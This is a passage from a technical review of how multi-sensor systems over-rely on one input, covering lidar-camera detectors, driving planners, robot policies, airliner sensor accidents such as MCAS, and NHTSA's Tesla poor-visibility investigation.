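All of this counts as over-reliance, but the causes need different remedies. Training with missing data can prepare a network for an empty input, but it can't help a network that needs LiDAR to place image features. A gentler test would replace the missing features with their training-set average, as Wu and colleagues did with depth video. This would keep the values closer to the range found in training, but it would not remove a dependence built into the design.

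### Sensors that keep sending bad data

Freezing a sensor's frames, as Yu and colleagues did, imitates a silent failure, while deleting its data imitates a fault that software could notice. TransFusion's score fell from 66.9 to 33.4 with half of the LiDAR frames frozen, but only to 65.9 with half of the camera frames frozen. Unfamiliar input can't easily explain the LiDAR loss, because each frozen scan looks normal on its own. The detector evidently made little use of the conflict between the old scans and the current camera images. Switching to a camera-only detector like DETR3D whenever the LiDAR froze would have given a score of roughly 51.

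A sensor that barely works can lower a detector's score more than a missing one. Park and colleagues tested two detectors whose training had included missing sensors, LiDAR among them. CMT scored 38.3 without LiDAR but only 25.9 with a single beam. Their own detector, MoME, scored 42.5 and 30.5. Both would have scored about 12 points higher with the last beam switched off. Training without LiDAR apparently did not teach either detector to ignore a LiDAR that had nearly failed.

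*Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026), which deals with sensors that are present but corrupted, reports an even larger gap. It tested MoME, a detector designed to cope with sensor failure, under simulated crosstalk, the false points that appear when a LiDAR picks up signals from another source. MoME scored 71.2 on clean data, 42.4 with LiDAR removed and 10.8 with crosstalk, so corrupted LiDAR data lowered its score by about 32 points more than missing LiDAR data did.

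Crosstalk did much less harm in other tests. Thai and colleagues also tested two detectors on KITTI-C, a corrupted version of another driving dataset, where crosstalk lowered the scores by about 1 point or less. It also did little harm to other detectors in published nuScenes results, though those results average five levels of severity and the MoME test used one. The extreme result may therefore be specific to MoME or to how the researchers generated the false points. Most other kinds of LiDAR noise lowered MoME's score by less than 2 points.

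When bad weather corrupts both sensors, using the degraded camera can make a fusion detector do better or worse than a LiDAR-only detector, depending on the kind of damage. At the second-highest of five levels of simulated snow, Zhang, Wang and Zuo report 7.0 for BEVFusion-MIT, 11.9 for the LiDAR-only CenterPoint and 0.0 for the camera-only DETR3D. The snow made the images useless to DETR3D, and BEVFusion-MIT may have lost accuracy by continuing to use them. In dense simulated fog, BEVFusion-MIT did better than CenterPoint, scoring 50.0 against 34.7.

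Thai and colleagues' results on KITTI-C also point to the camera branch. Snow lowered the car-detection score of one fusion detector from 85.9 to 34.6. Adding small modules that corrected only the detector's camera features raised the score to 54.7. Much of the drop therefore probably came through the images, although the modules may also have learned to compensate for poor LiDAR data.

### Cameras with radar, and deliberate interference

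LiDAR dominates most of the detectors above, but the camera usually dominates in systems that combine cameras with radar. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed one sensor at a time in five such models, two that detect objects and three that estimate the distance to each point in an image. The disturbances included blurred or distorted images, missing or false radar points, and wrong radar distances.

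Strong blur in the camera images lowered the mAP of the object detector CRN from 47.3 to 35.3, a loss of a quarter. Removing 70 per cent of the radar points lowered it from 57.5 to 55.9, a loss of 3 per cent. Only the relative losses are comparable, because CRN's clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests. The other detector, RADIANT, also lost about a quarter of its score to strong blur and 3 per cent to missing radar points. Wrong radar distances did somewhat more harm than missing points. CRN lost 8 per cent of its score when the distance errors were 200 per cent.

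The camera figures may understate the dependence, since Zhou and colleagues altered only images from the front camera, one of six on the vehicle. CRN's score levelled off at about 35 under several kinds of strong blur, probably because the front images had become useless while the other cameras still supplied most of the remaining detections. Blurring all six cameras could lower the score much further.

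The distance estimators depended even more on the images. In one, strong vertical blur raised the average error to about five times normal, whereas losing 70 per cent of the radar points raised it by 3 per cent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how these systems treat radar. The object detectors usually propose objects from the camera features, and they keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This filters out false radar points, but it also means that radar can do little to reveal a pedestrian the camera has missed, and detecting such pedestrians is one of the main reasons to install radar.

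Zhou and colleagues did not test a radar-only detector, so their results show dependence on cameras but not over-reliance as defined here. The radar points in nuScenes are sparse, so a detector built for them alone might also do poorly. If so, part of the loss is unavoidable, as it was with LiDAR.

A sensor that contributes little on average can still do harm. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that deliberate interference with the camera alone could cause large errors in camera-LiDAR detectors, even though the camera is usually the less important sensor in them. The score after removing a sensor is therefore not an upper bound on the harm that misleading data from that sensor can do.

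### From detection scores to driving

Nearly all these results come from simulated faults in recorded drives. Yu and colleagues applied one fault at a time to the whole test set, although they note that such faults are rare on the road. Their tests measure how a detector responds to a fault, but not how often the fault occurs or how long it lasts. They also omit combinations of faults, such as a dirty camera on a vehicle whose LiDAR has shifted. The simulated weather tests do disturb both sensors, but real rain or snow may affect them in ways the simulation misses.

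Missing a pedestrian in a recorded drive has no consequences. In a real car, the tracking software might keep track of the pedestrian for a second or two, or the planner might slow the car because the road ahead is uncertain. But a brief failure could also happen when it is most dangerous, and an average score counts that error the same as any other.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, came closer to real driving by testing a complete system, Baidu's Apollo. They modelled faults in each part of a camera and a LiDAR. Some began in the sensor, such as a lens cracked by a stone or a LiDAR knocked out of position on a bumpy road. Others came from outside, such as raindrops on a lens or strong light that overwhelms a LiDAR's detector.

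The researchers ran Apollo in simulation with and without a fault in the same traffic scene. This let them separate unsafe driving caused by the fault from unsafe driving that occurs even when the sensors work, which earlier fault-injection studies had not done. A search program then varied the faults, using the results of earlier runs to find settings that led to unsafe driving. It found safety violations caused by the faults, and the researchers reproduced more than 60 per cent of them in physical tests with an Apollo vehicle. Because the program searched for failures, the number it found does not show how often they would happen on the road.

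The result matters because Apollo uses late fusion, which Yu and colleagues had recommended wherever jointly trained detectors fail when a sensor is lost. Even with separate networks, the combined system can act on bad data from one sensor. Tian and colleagues compared the faulty car with one without the fault, so they did not measure over-reliance itself. That would require a third car, built to drive on the remaining sensor alone.

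## Experiments on driving planners and robot controllers

Many driving planners and robot controllers take measurements of the machine itself as an input. In a car, these are called ego status and include speed, acceleration and turning rate, while in a robot they are called proprioception and include joint and hand positions. Both are short lists of precise numbers that are easier to learn from than images, so the theory of learning speeds suggests that training will favour them. Most of the systems described here learned by imitation, which means they were trained to produce outputs that resemble what a human driver or operator did in the same situation.

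### Planners that extrapolate their own speed

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, took away a planner's images or gave it a wrong speed. They mainly tested VAD, which uses camera images and ego status to plan the car's path for the next three seconds. They scored the planned path by its average distance from the path the human driver took in the nuScenes recordings. For comparison, they trained Ego-MLP, a small network that receives ego status and a driving command such as "turn left", but no images.

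| Planner | Average path error |
|---|---|
| Rule: go straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m |
| Ego-MLP (no images) | 0.35 m |
| VAD | 0.37 m |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 m |
| VAD with its speed input set to zero | 6.16 m |
| VAD trained without ego status | 1.25 m |
| BEV-Planner, a simpler network, trained without ego status | 0.55 m |

With blank images, the planner VAD could not detect any objects, yet its path error rose by only 0.09 m. With intact images and the speed input set to zero, the error rose by 5.79 m. Halving the speed input gave an error of 3.19 m, and raising it by half gave 3.20 m. Both are about half the error at zero speed, as expected if the planner mostly multiplied the speed it was given by time.

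The version of VAD trained without ego status is the single-sensor reference. With this reference, 0.88 m of the 5.79 m is unavoidable because the cameras could not supply the missing information, and the other 4.91 m comes from over-reliance on ego status. With BEV-Planner as the reference, the unavoidable part is 0.18 m. A false speed reading of zero is a silent failure because zero is a normal speed for a car and only the images show that the reading is wrong.

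Blank images did more harm than the small change in path error suggests. The share of planned paths that hit an obstacle rose from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent, and the share that crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.47 to 3.71 per cent.

### Why recordings reward the shortcut

In these open-loop tests, the planner proposes a path at each moment, but the recording always continues as the human drove. Li and colleagues found that 73.9 per cent of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where keeping the current speed is usually close to correct. The go-straight rule beat the version of VAD that had only images.

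Training on recordings also encourages causal confusion, in which a network treats a by-product of the driver's decision as its cause. Suppose a driver sees a red light and brakes. A moment later the recorded speed is already falling, and a planner can predict the rest of the braking from speed alone. It needs to see the light only to predict the start of braking, which makes up a tiny share of the training examples. The human driver always starts the braking in a recording, but the planner has to start it on the road. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes such planners as driving by inertia rather than by sight.

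A planner that uses its cameras better can get a worse average score. When Li and colleagues also trained BEV-Planner to recognise the road layout, its collision rate fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent in turns but rose from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent on straight roads. The overall rate got worse because turns make up only about 13 per cent of the test scenes.

Li and colleagues proposed counting how often a planned path crosses the road edge. Ego-MLP scored 2.93 per cent, worse than the 1.59 per cent of UniAD, a planner that uses cameras. But this measure can also mislead, because a car that hardly moves rarely leaves the road. VAD scored 1.23 per cent with its speed set to zero, better than with the correct speed.

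Some evidence suggests that ego status also changes what a network learns from images. When BEV-Planner was given ego status, its training error fell much faster, and its image features concentrated on the area around and behind the car instead of the road ahead. Li and colleagues suspect that the network no longer needed the images. These results fit the learning-speed explanation but do not prove it.

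### A planner with two branches

Tang and colleagues accept that straight driving in the data makes the problem worse, but attribute most of it to the design of the networks. VAD mixes ego status into its overhead grid at an early stage, so the planner can use speed without interpreting the scene. Their alternative, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. The scene branch builds its grid without ego status, identifies road users and lanes, and produces a plan. The ego branch uses ego status and produces a plan without identifying anything. A fusion module starts from a summary of the scene branch's grid and combines the two plans by attention.

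Without ego status, the scene branch cannot correct earlier images for the car's own motion, so moving objects blur. Tang and colleagues therefore train the scene branch's features to resemble those of the ego branch. They acknowledge that this could let speed information back in, but argue that the effect is negligible.

They tested AdaptiveAD and their own version of VAD with wrong speeds on nuScenes and in Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop simulator, so the car carries out each plan and its sensors then measure the result.

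| Speed input | Path error, VAD | Path error, AdaptiveAD | Closed-loop success, VAD | Closed-loop success, AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m | 16.9% | 19.2% |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 2.41 m | 13.2% | 16.4% |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 3.22 m | 2.74 m | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m | 3.5% | 5.8% |

When the speed input was set to zero, path error rose by 808 per cent for VAD and 768 per cent for AdaptiveAD. AdaptiveAD was more accurate overall, but its relative dependence on speed was almost the same. Its error with zero speed, 4.08 m, was also far above the 1.25 m that Li and colleagues measured for VAD without ego status, although the two groups' versions of VAD are not identical. Giving the scene its own branch evidently does not stop the fusion module from relying on a wrong speed.

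The closed-loop results favour AdaptiveAD somewhat more. When the speed input was set to zero, AdaptiveAD lost 70 per cent of its successes and VAD lost 80 per cent. However, both planners failed most routes even with the correct speed. The comparison also includes no planner trained without a speed input, so it cannot show how much of the loss was avoidable.

On the recordings, VAD's path error was almost the same whether its speed was understated or overstated by half. In the closed-loop test, understating the speed reduced VAD's successes by 22 per cent, and overstating it reduced them by 57 per cent. A likely reason is that a planner that underestimates its speed slows the car down and gains time to react, while one that overestimates it speeds the car up, which raises the next reading further.

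### Robots that rely on their joint readings

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, found a similar shortcut in robot arms. In one task, a robot picks up a pen and puts it in a holder. All 300 demonstrations used a table 80 cm high. A policy (the network that chooses the robot's movements) trained on images and hand position succeeded in all 30 trials at that height, but failed in all 30 at 72 cm and all 30 at 90 cm.

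The researchers then shifted the reported hand height by the difference in table height, and the same policy succeeded in every trial at both new heights. The height reading had therefore caused the failures, even though it was accurate. During training, each hand height had coincided with a particular movement, and those pairings no longer held on a table of a different height.

Training policies without proprioception raised average success from 0 to 85 per cent at new heights and from 6 to 64 per cent when objects or arms were shifted horizontally. At the original positions, policies with and without proprioception did about equally well.

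The improvement depended on two conditions:

- **Relative hand movements.** The policy had to output commands such as "move 2 cm down". With absolute hand positions or joint angles as outputs, success at new positions was zero even without proprioception. Relative joint movements failed too, because the same change in a joint moves the hand differently depending on the arm's posture.
- **A sufficient view of the task.** In the pen task, success at new heights was 22 per cent with only an overhead camera, 87 per cent with an ordinary wrist camera added, and 98 per cent with two wide-angle wrist cameras instead. Ordinary wrist cameras were enough for some other tasks, including folding a shirt.

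Removing proprioception exposed a second shortcut, through the overhead camera. On a table 100 cm high, the policy with wide-angle wrist cameras always failed when it also had the overhead camera and always succeeded without it. The overhead image changes with table height, while a wrist camera moves with the hand, so its views can stay similar to those in training. Zhao and colleagues also report that policies without proprioception may need more training when the background changes.

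A robot's starting posture can mislead a policy in the same way. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (Jung and Park, 2026) studied a humanoid that picks up an apple with either hand. In the early training data, the starting posture depended on which side the apple was on. The policy tended to choose a hand by posture instead of locating the apple, which is another case of causal confusion.

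In a later test, one posture made a policy reach with its right hand for apples on the left. Changing two joint values in the right arm cut right-hand attempts from 7 of 8 trials to 0 of 4, while changing two other joints did not have this effect. These changes also alter how the arm appears in the camera images, so the test does not isolate the effect of proprioception. Covering the right wrist camera reduced wrong choices from 97 to 41 per cent, which shows that the images contributed.

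Success rates rose when the training data was more varied, with each of eight starting postures paired with apples on both sides. Over six test postures, success increased from 5.8 to 63.3 per cent without wrist cameras and from 14.2 to 72.5 per cent with them. The study covers one task and one robot, and some of its comparisons use few trials.

Other policies seem to make little use of proprioception. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, changed the hardware of a simulated robot arm in eleven ways but kept its tasks the same. They tested vision-language-action models, which turn images and a written instruction into movements. Average success across eight models fell from 93.2 per cent with normal hardware to 76.7 per cent at the middle level of change and 50.9 per cent at the highest. At the middle level, moving the scene camera reduced success the most, while random errors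 in the reported hand position had no measurable effect. One model still succeeded in 97 per cent of episodes when the reported position was completely corrupted.

The two results are compatible. A different table height shifts every hand position in the same direction, whereas random errors vary around the true value and can partly cancel out over time. The policies also learned from different data. Cui and colleagues corrupted only the position reported to the policy, while the low-level controller that moves the joints still had the true one. When they added errors of 2 cm to the controller's estimate, success fell from 96 to 47 per cent. A real joint-sensor fault would probably affect both the policy and the controller.

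### Black and frozen camera images

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite fault, in which the joint readings stay correct and a camera fails. Their robots had a scene camera that showed the whole workspace and a wrist camera that showed the area around the gripper. During a fault, one camera either delivered only black images (a blackout) or kept repeating the image from the moment the fault began (a freeze).

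Freezing a camera's image reduced task success more than blacking it out. In simulation, the model π0.5 succeeded in 28.9 per cent of episodes with the scene camera black and 5.8 per cent with it frozen. GR00T succeeded in 51.6 and 9.3 per cent. Both faults did more harm on the wrist camera, where π0.5 succeeded in 13.1 per cent of episodes with a blackout and 3.6 per cent with a freeze, and GR00T in 12.2 and 0 per cent.

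Physical behaviour differed even more. The next table gives the share of π0.5 episodes on one set of tasks, with the fault present from the start. "High force" means a contact force above 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second.

| Camera fault | Task success | Disturbed another object | High force | Exceeded a joint speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
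| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

A black wrist camera mostly made the robot fail without much contact, while a frozen one often made it push hard against its surroundings. When the fault began after the gripper had closed, policies without proprioception dropped the object more often if the camera went black (28.7 per cent of episodes for π0.5 and 42.7 per cent for GR00T) than if it froze (6.7 per cent for both). Policies with proprioception dropped the object much less often, and the difference between the two faults was too small to be sure it was real.

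Task success followed a similar pattern in tests on a real arm, with ten trials per condition. π0.5 put a block in a bowl in all ten trials with working cameras, nine with the scene camera black and five with it frozen, but in none with the wrist camera black or frozen. In two of the nine successful blackout trials, the robot touched something it should not have. Without proprioception, π0.5 failed every trial with a scene-camera fault. Removing proprioception, as Zhao and colleagues did, may therefore make a robot more adaptable but less able to cope with a failed camera.

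### How feedback makes errors grow or shrink

A controller's actions change what its sensors measure next, so it can correct its mistakes if the sensors still show them. Suppose a gripper is 10 cm from an object and the controller moves it 20 per cent of the distance the camera measures at each step. The steps get shorter as the gripper approaches if the camera is working. But if the camera is frozen, the object always appears 10 cm away, so the gripper moves 2 cm every time, reaches the object after five steps and keeps going.

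| Distance left after | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working camera | 10 cm | 8 cm | 6.4 cm | 3.3 cm | 1.1 cm |
| Frozen camera | 10 cm | 8 cm | 6 cm | 0 cm | 10 cm too far |

The first command is the same whether the camera is frozen or working normally. In tests by Suh and colleagues, freezing the wrist camera barely changed the direction of their models' movements during the first second, but between 2.5 and 4 seconds the directions were almost unrelated to those in a normal run. A brief test, or one that scores each command separately, could therefore miss most of the harm from a frozen image.

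How often a policy observes the result of its actions also affects its success. The policies in LIBERO-RIG learned at 20 commands per second. At that rate the arm completes only about 17 per cent of a requested movement before the next command arrives, so the policies learn to command large movements. When Cui and colleagues cut the rate to five per second, the arm completed about 64 per cent of each movement and overshot, and average success fell to 15.3 per cent. Giving one model four times as long to finish the task recovered little of the lost success, but keeping the time between observations unchanged restored about 80 per cent of its normal success.

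Whether a model outputs absolute positions or relative movements also affects whether its errors shrink. Cui and colleagues rotated the directions in which the arm carried out its commands, as a badly calibrated camera mounting would. X-VLA, which outputs absolute hand positions, succeeded in 96.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 97.6 per cent normally. The other seven fully tested models averaged between 46 and 78 per cent. An absolute target stays in place, so each new command can reduce the remaining distance, whereas errors in relative movements can add up. X-VLA also differs in its training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the output format.

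Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with a drawback of absolute positions. When the table height changed, X-VLA had the lowest average success of the eight models, at 55.5 per cent.

### Over-reliance or missing information

As with the object detectors, performance may drop after a camera fails partly because that camera supplied information that no other input has. Suh and colleagues tested this by hiding the objects from one camera while leaving them visible to the other. For policies without proprioception, hiding the objects from the scene camera cut success from about 95 per cent to 36 per cent for π0.5 and 57 per cent for GR00T. Hiding them from the wrist camera cut success to between 0 and 2.7 per cent, with or without proprioception.

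Other results suggest that when a camera is blacked out, the remaining inputs hold more information than the policies use. Suh and colleagues trained a version of π0.5 with the scene images blacked out in a fifth of its examples, a form of modality dropout. With the scene camera black, this version succeeded in 94.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 22 per cent for the ordinary version. The wrist camera and joint readings therefore held enough information, and nearly all of the ordinary version's loss came from over-reliance on the scene camera. Similar training also improved success with a black wrist camera, so the earlier scores near zero probably overstate how much information only that camera can supply.

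Part of the loss occurs because a black image is unlike the training images. When Suh and colleagues replaced the black image's features with the average features of normal training images, the success rate with the scene camera black rose from 22.7 to 64.7 per cent without retraining. But the share of episodes in which the robot disturbed other objects also rose, from 6.7 to 13.3 per cent, and the same replacement lowered GR00T's success rate.

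Unfamiliar images can also make a policy fail when they contain the information it needs. In *WARP-VLA*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) shifted and tilted the wrist camera, which left π0.5 with an average success rate of 39.2 per cent. They then added a module that converts features from the new view into ones resembling the original view. Success rose to 78.3 per cent with the policy unchanged, so the shifted images contained enough information for at least that success rate.

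Joint readings (proprioception) are the clearest example of a real limit, because they give the position of the arm but not of the objects. When Suh and colleagues hid most of the arm from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7 per cent of episodes without proprioception and 63.3 per cent with it. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, it succeeded in 2.7 per cent with or without proprioception. Better use of the scene camera might raise that figure.

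## Accident investigations and vehicle safety records

The experiments above used faults that researchers chose and applied to recordings, simulators or test machines. Accident investigations start from a fault that occurred in service, and the best of them reconstruct how the automation responded to the bad data. The most detailed public cases come from airliners. In all of the aircraft below, engineers wrote the logic that determined how much each sensor counted. The cases are therefore evidence of the harm a silent fault does once one input dominates, but not of how training makes an input dominant.

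### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. In each crash, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong angle-of-attack reading. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

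According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, the aircraft had two independent angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. Each had a vane that lined up with the airflow and two internal devices that measured the vane's angle. Computers monitored these devices' circuits, and if they found a fault, the aircraft ignored the reading and reported the problem. The left sensor had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair and read about 21 degrees too high, but its circuits worked, so it raised no fault signal. The sensors had no scheduled maintenance, so technicians checked them only after a reported fault or an obvious malfunction.

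Both flight control computers contained MCAS, but it was active in only one of them on any given flight. After power-up this was the left computer, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. Each computer used the angle of attack sensor on its own side. In fusion terms, one sensor had a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, and these weights could swap on the next flight. The same faulty sensor could therefore control MCAS on one flight and not affect it on another.

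Boeing intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres flown by hand with the flaps up. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Once the angle had fallen far enough, it moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

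With a working sensor, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle and the correction ends. The Lion Air sensor read far too high, so the measured angle stayed above the threshold even when MCAS lowered the nose, and MCAS kept correcting. The gripper with a frozen camera in the previous section fails for a similar reason, because its controller never receives the reading that would make it stop.

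MCAS also weakened an older safeguard. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column cut off any automatic command that was moving the stabiliser the other way. MCAS had to lower the nose while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing changed the first officer's switching module to suspend this cutoff while MCAS was active.

### The evidence that MCAS did not use

The second sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was working, and other systems on board compared left and right readings. According to KNKT, one message appeared on the pilots' displays if the two airspeeds differed by more than 5 knots for more than 5 seconds, and another if the two altitudes differed by more than 200 feet for more than 5 seconds. A third message, AOA DISAGREE, was supposed to appear if the two angles of attack differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. None of these comparisons affected MCAS.

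The third message never appeared on the Lion Air aircraft, although the conditions for it were met. Boeing required it on every 737 MAX, but the software activated it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. Lion Air was not among the roughly 20 per cent of airlines that had. Boeing discovered the discrepancy in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020. The message might not have helped much, because the procedure for it gave the crew no action to take.

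A version of MCAS that used only the right sensor would have had no reason to act on this flight. By the definition used for detectors and planners, the false activation counts entirely as over-reliance, because the right sensor provided all the information MCAS needed. KNKT concluded that dependence on a single sensor had left MCAS vulnerable to that sensor's errors, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Among the other causes KNKT found was Boeing's assumption, which followed US guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely.

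On the Ethiopian flight, one sensor's reading went wrong just after take-off. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019) records that the left stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, then ran until near the end of the flight. Centre for Aviation's *Ethiopia Ministry of Transport releases report on Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), citing the interim report, states that the left and right readings differed until shortly before the crash.

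Investigators never agreed on why that sensor failed. In its final report, Ethiopia blamed electrical problems dating from the aircraft's production, which it said had disabled the sensor's heater. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, found that the vane had broken off when something struck it, most likely a bird. The explanation of what MCAS did with the sensor's readings came from the system's design, which anyone with the documents could check. France's investigation agency, BEA (2023), agreed with Ethiopia on that explanation but wanted more attention to the crew's actions early in the flight.

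Boeing's redesigned software compares the two sensors and stops MCAS from acting when they disagree. A disagreement shows that at least one sensor is wrong but not which one, so switching the function off is safer than choosing between them. This is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. An automated car, however, must still decide whether the road is clear when its sensors disagree.

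### Three more airliners

A false reading from one radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, led to the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 near Amsterdam in February 2009. During the approach, the left altimeter showed a height of −8 feet while the aircraft was still well above the ground. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, took its height from that altimeter and reduced power to idle, as it would just before touchdown. The right altimeter was working, but the autothrottle did not use it. The aircraft slowed until it stalled, and nine people died. Dutch investigators recommended improving the altimeters' reliability and the autothrottle's response to false heights.

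XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320 with three angle-of-attack sensors, crashed off Perpignan in November 2008, killing all seven people on board. Before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without protecting the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the climb, leaving both stuck at nearly the same angle. The flight computers treated a reading that disagreed with the other two as faulty, so they rejected the only correct one. The crew then slowed the aircraft to check its low-speed protection, which depended on the angle of attack and did not activate. French investigators' recommendations included clearer rules for flights of this kind, which carry no paying passengers.

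The system on XL Airways' aircraft selected values on which sensors agreed, with no built-in preference for any one sensor, and a single event had made two sensors agree on a wrong value. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several channels that engineers had counted as independent.

In October 2008, one of the three air data units on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, began sending brief, intermittent spikes in its angle-of-attack readings, while the other two units kept supplying good data. To filter out such spikes, the flight computers held an earlier value for 1.2 seconds after a jump and then returned to the current reading. This worked for a single short spike, but if a second one arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers accepted it as genuine. The aircraft pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people, but landed safely. Airbus later rewrote the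 filter.

In each case, the automation acted on plausible but false data while correct data from another sensor was available on board. Learned fusion can fail in the same way, as TransFusion did when half of its LiDAR scans were frozen. The flaw is harder to find in a trained network, however, because no specification describes how the network combines its sensor data. An engineer could see from the MCAS specification that it used one sensor at a time, and could work out from the Qantas filter's 1.2-second rule which pattern of spikes would defeat the filter.

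### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is still investigating how Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), behaves when glare, fog or dust degrades its cameras. This investigation is the most relevant official record for road vehicles. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it.

| Date | Event |
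|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone |
| 28 November 2023 | Fatal crash in reduced visibility |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports that crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts work on an update to its detector for degraded cameras |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis |
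| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
| 23 September 2026 | Extended deadline for eight of Tesla's answers |

When Tesla stopped using radar, it added software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and to warn the driver. The alleged defect is a failure of this software. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

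Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The document that opened the engineering analysis extends the concern to the updated detector. NHTSA estimates there that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles and says it will examine six more recent incidents. At that point, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

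These crashes involve missing information rather than over-reliance as defined in the first section. A car that drives by cameras alone has no radar to underuse, and when glare dazzles all its forward cameras, the car has no other sensor that could do better. The investigation is relevant to the other half of the problem, which is whether a system detects that its dominant input has gone bad. An image washed out by the sun arrives on time and in the right format, so a check for missing data would pass it. Because the driver is the only fallback, a warning just before impact is almost useless.

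NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the letter of 2 July, shows what the agency thinks it needs to judge a detector of degraded cameras. The agency asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test data contained, where Tesla set the thresholds, and how often the detector was right, missed a degraded camera or raised a false alarm. It also asks what Tesla changed from April 2023 onwards to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real problems. The agency also asks about a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which matters because a detector that works well can still fail to protect anyone if the driver does not notice the alert.

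Three of the requests relate more directly to sensor fusion. NHTSA asks for the role of each sensor in every version of the system from 2020 to 2026, and for any comparisons of performance across versions or configurations. It also asks for all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of driving by cameras alone. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title is not evidence of what radar would have done in the nine crashes. But if Tesla ran the same scenes with and without radar, the results could show how much of the performance loss in glare or fog a second kind of sensor would have prevented.

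In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight answers, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation had not led to a recall by mid-October. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, which runs to a crash on 13 October 2026, lists the March upgrade as the latest step. The recall in the article's title dates from December 2023 and concerned weak safeguards against driver misuse, not sensors. No known recall of an automated vehicle from 2025 or 2026 was issued because of one degraded sensor.

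### What crash records leave out

No official investigation appears to have attributed a crash to learned fusion weights. Such crashes may be rare, or they may happen without anyone recording the cause. The available records don't show which is true, and there are good reasons to expect gaps in them.

Suppose a car with a camera and a radar approaches a stopped lorry in low sun. The radar returns an echo from the lorry, the camera image is almost white, and the fused detector reports an empty road. The car's log might contain the detected objects, the planned path, the speed and the moment of braking. An investigator would see that the system failed to detect the lorry, which is close to how NHTSA describes the Tesla crashes. That description would fit a radar too weak to pick out the lorry or a detector that mistook the echo for a bridge, as well as over-reliance on the camera, in which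 the network had learned to ignore radar whenever the camera showed nothing.

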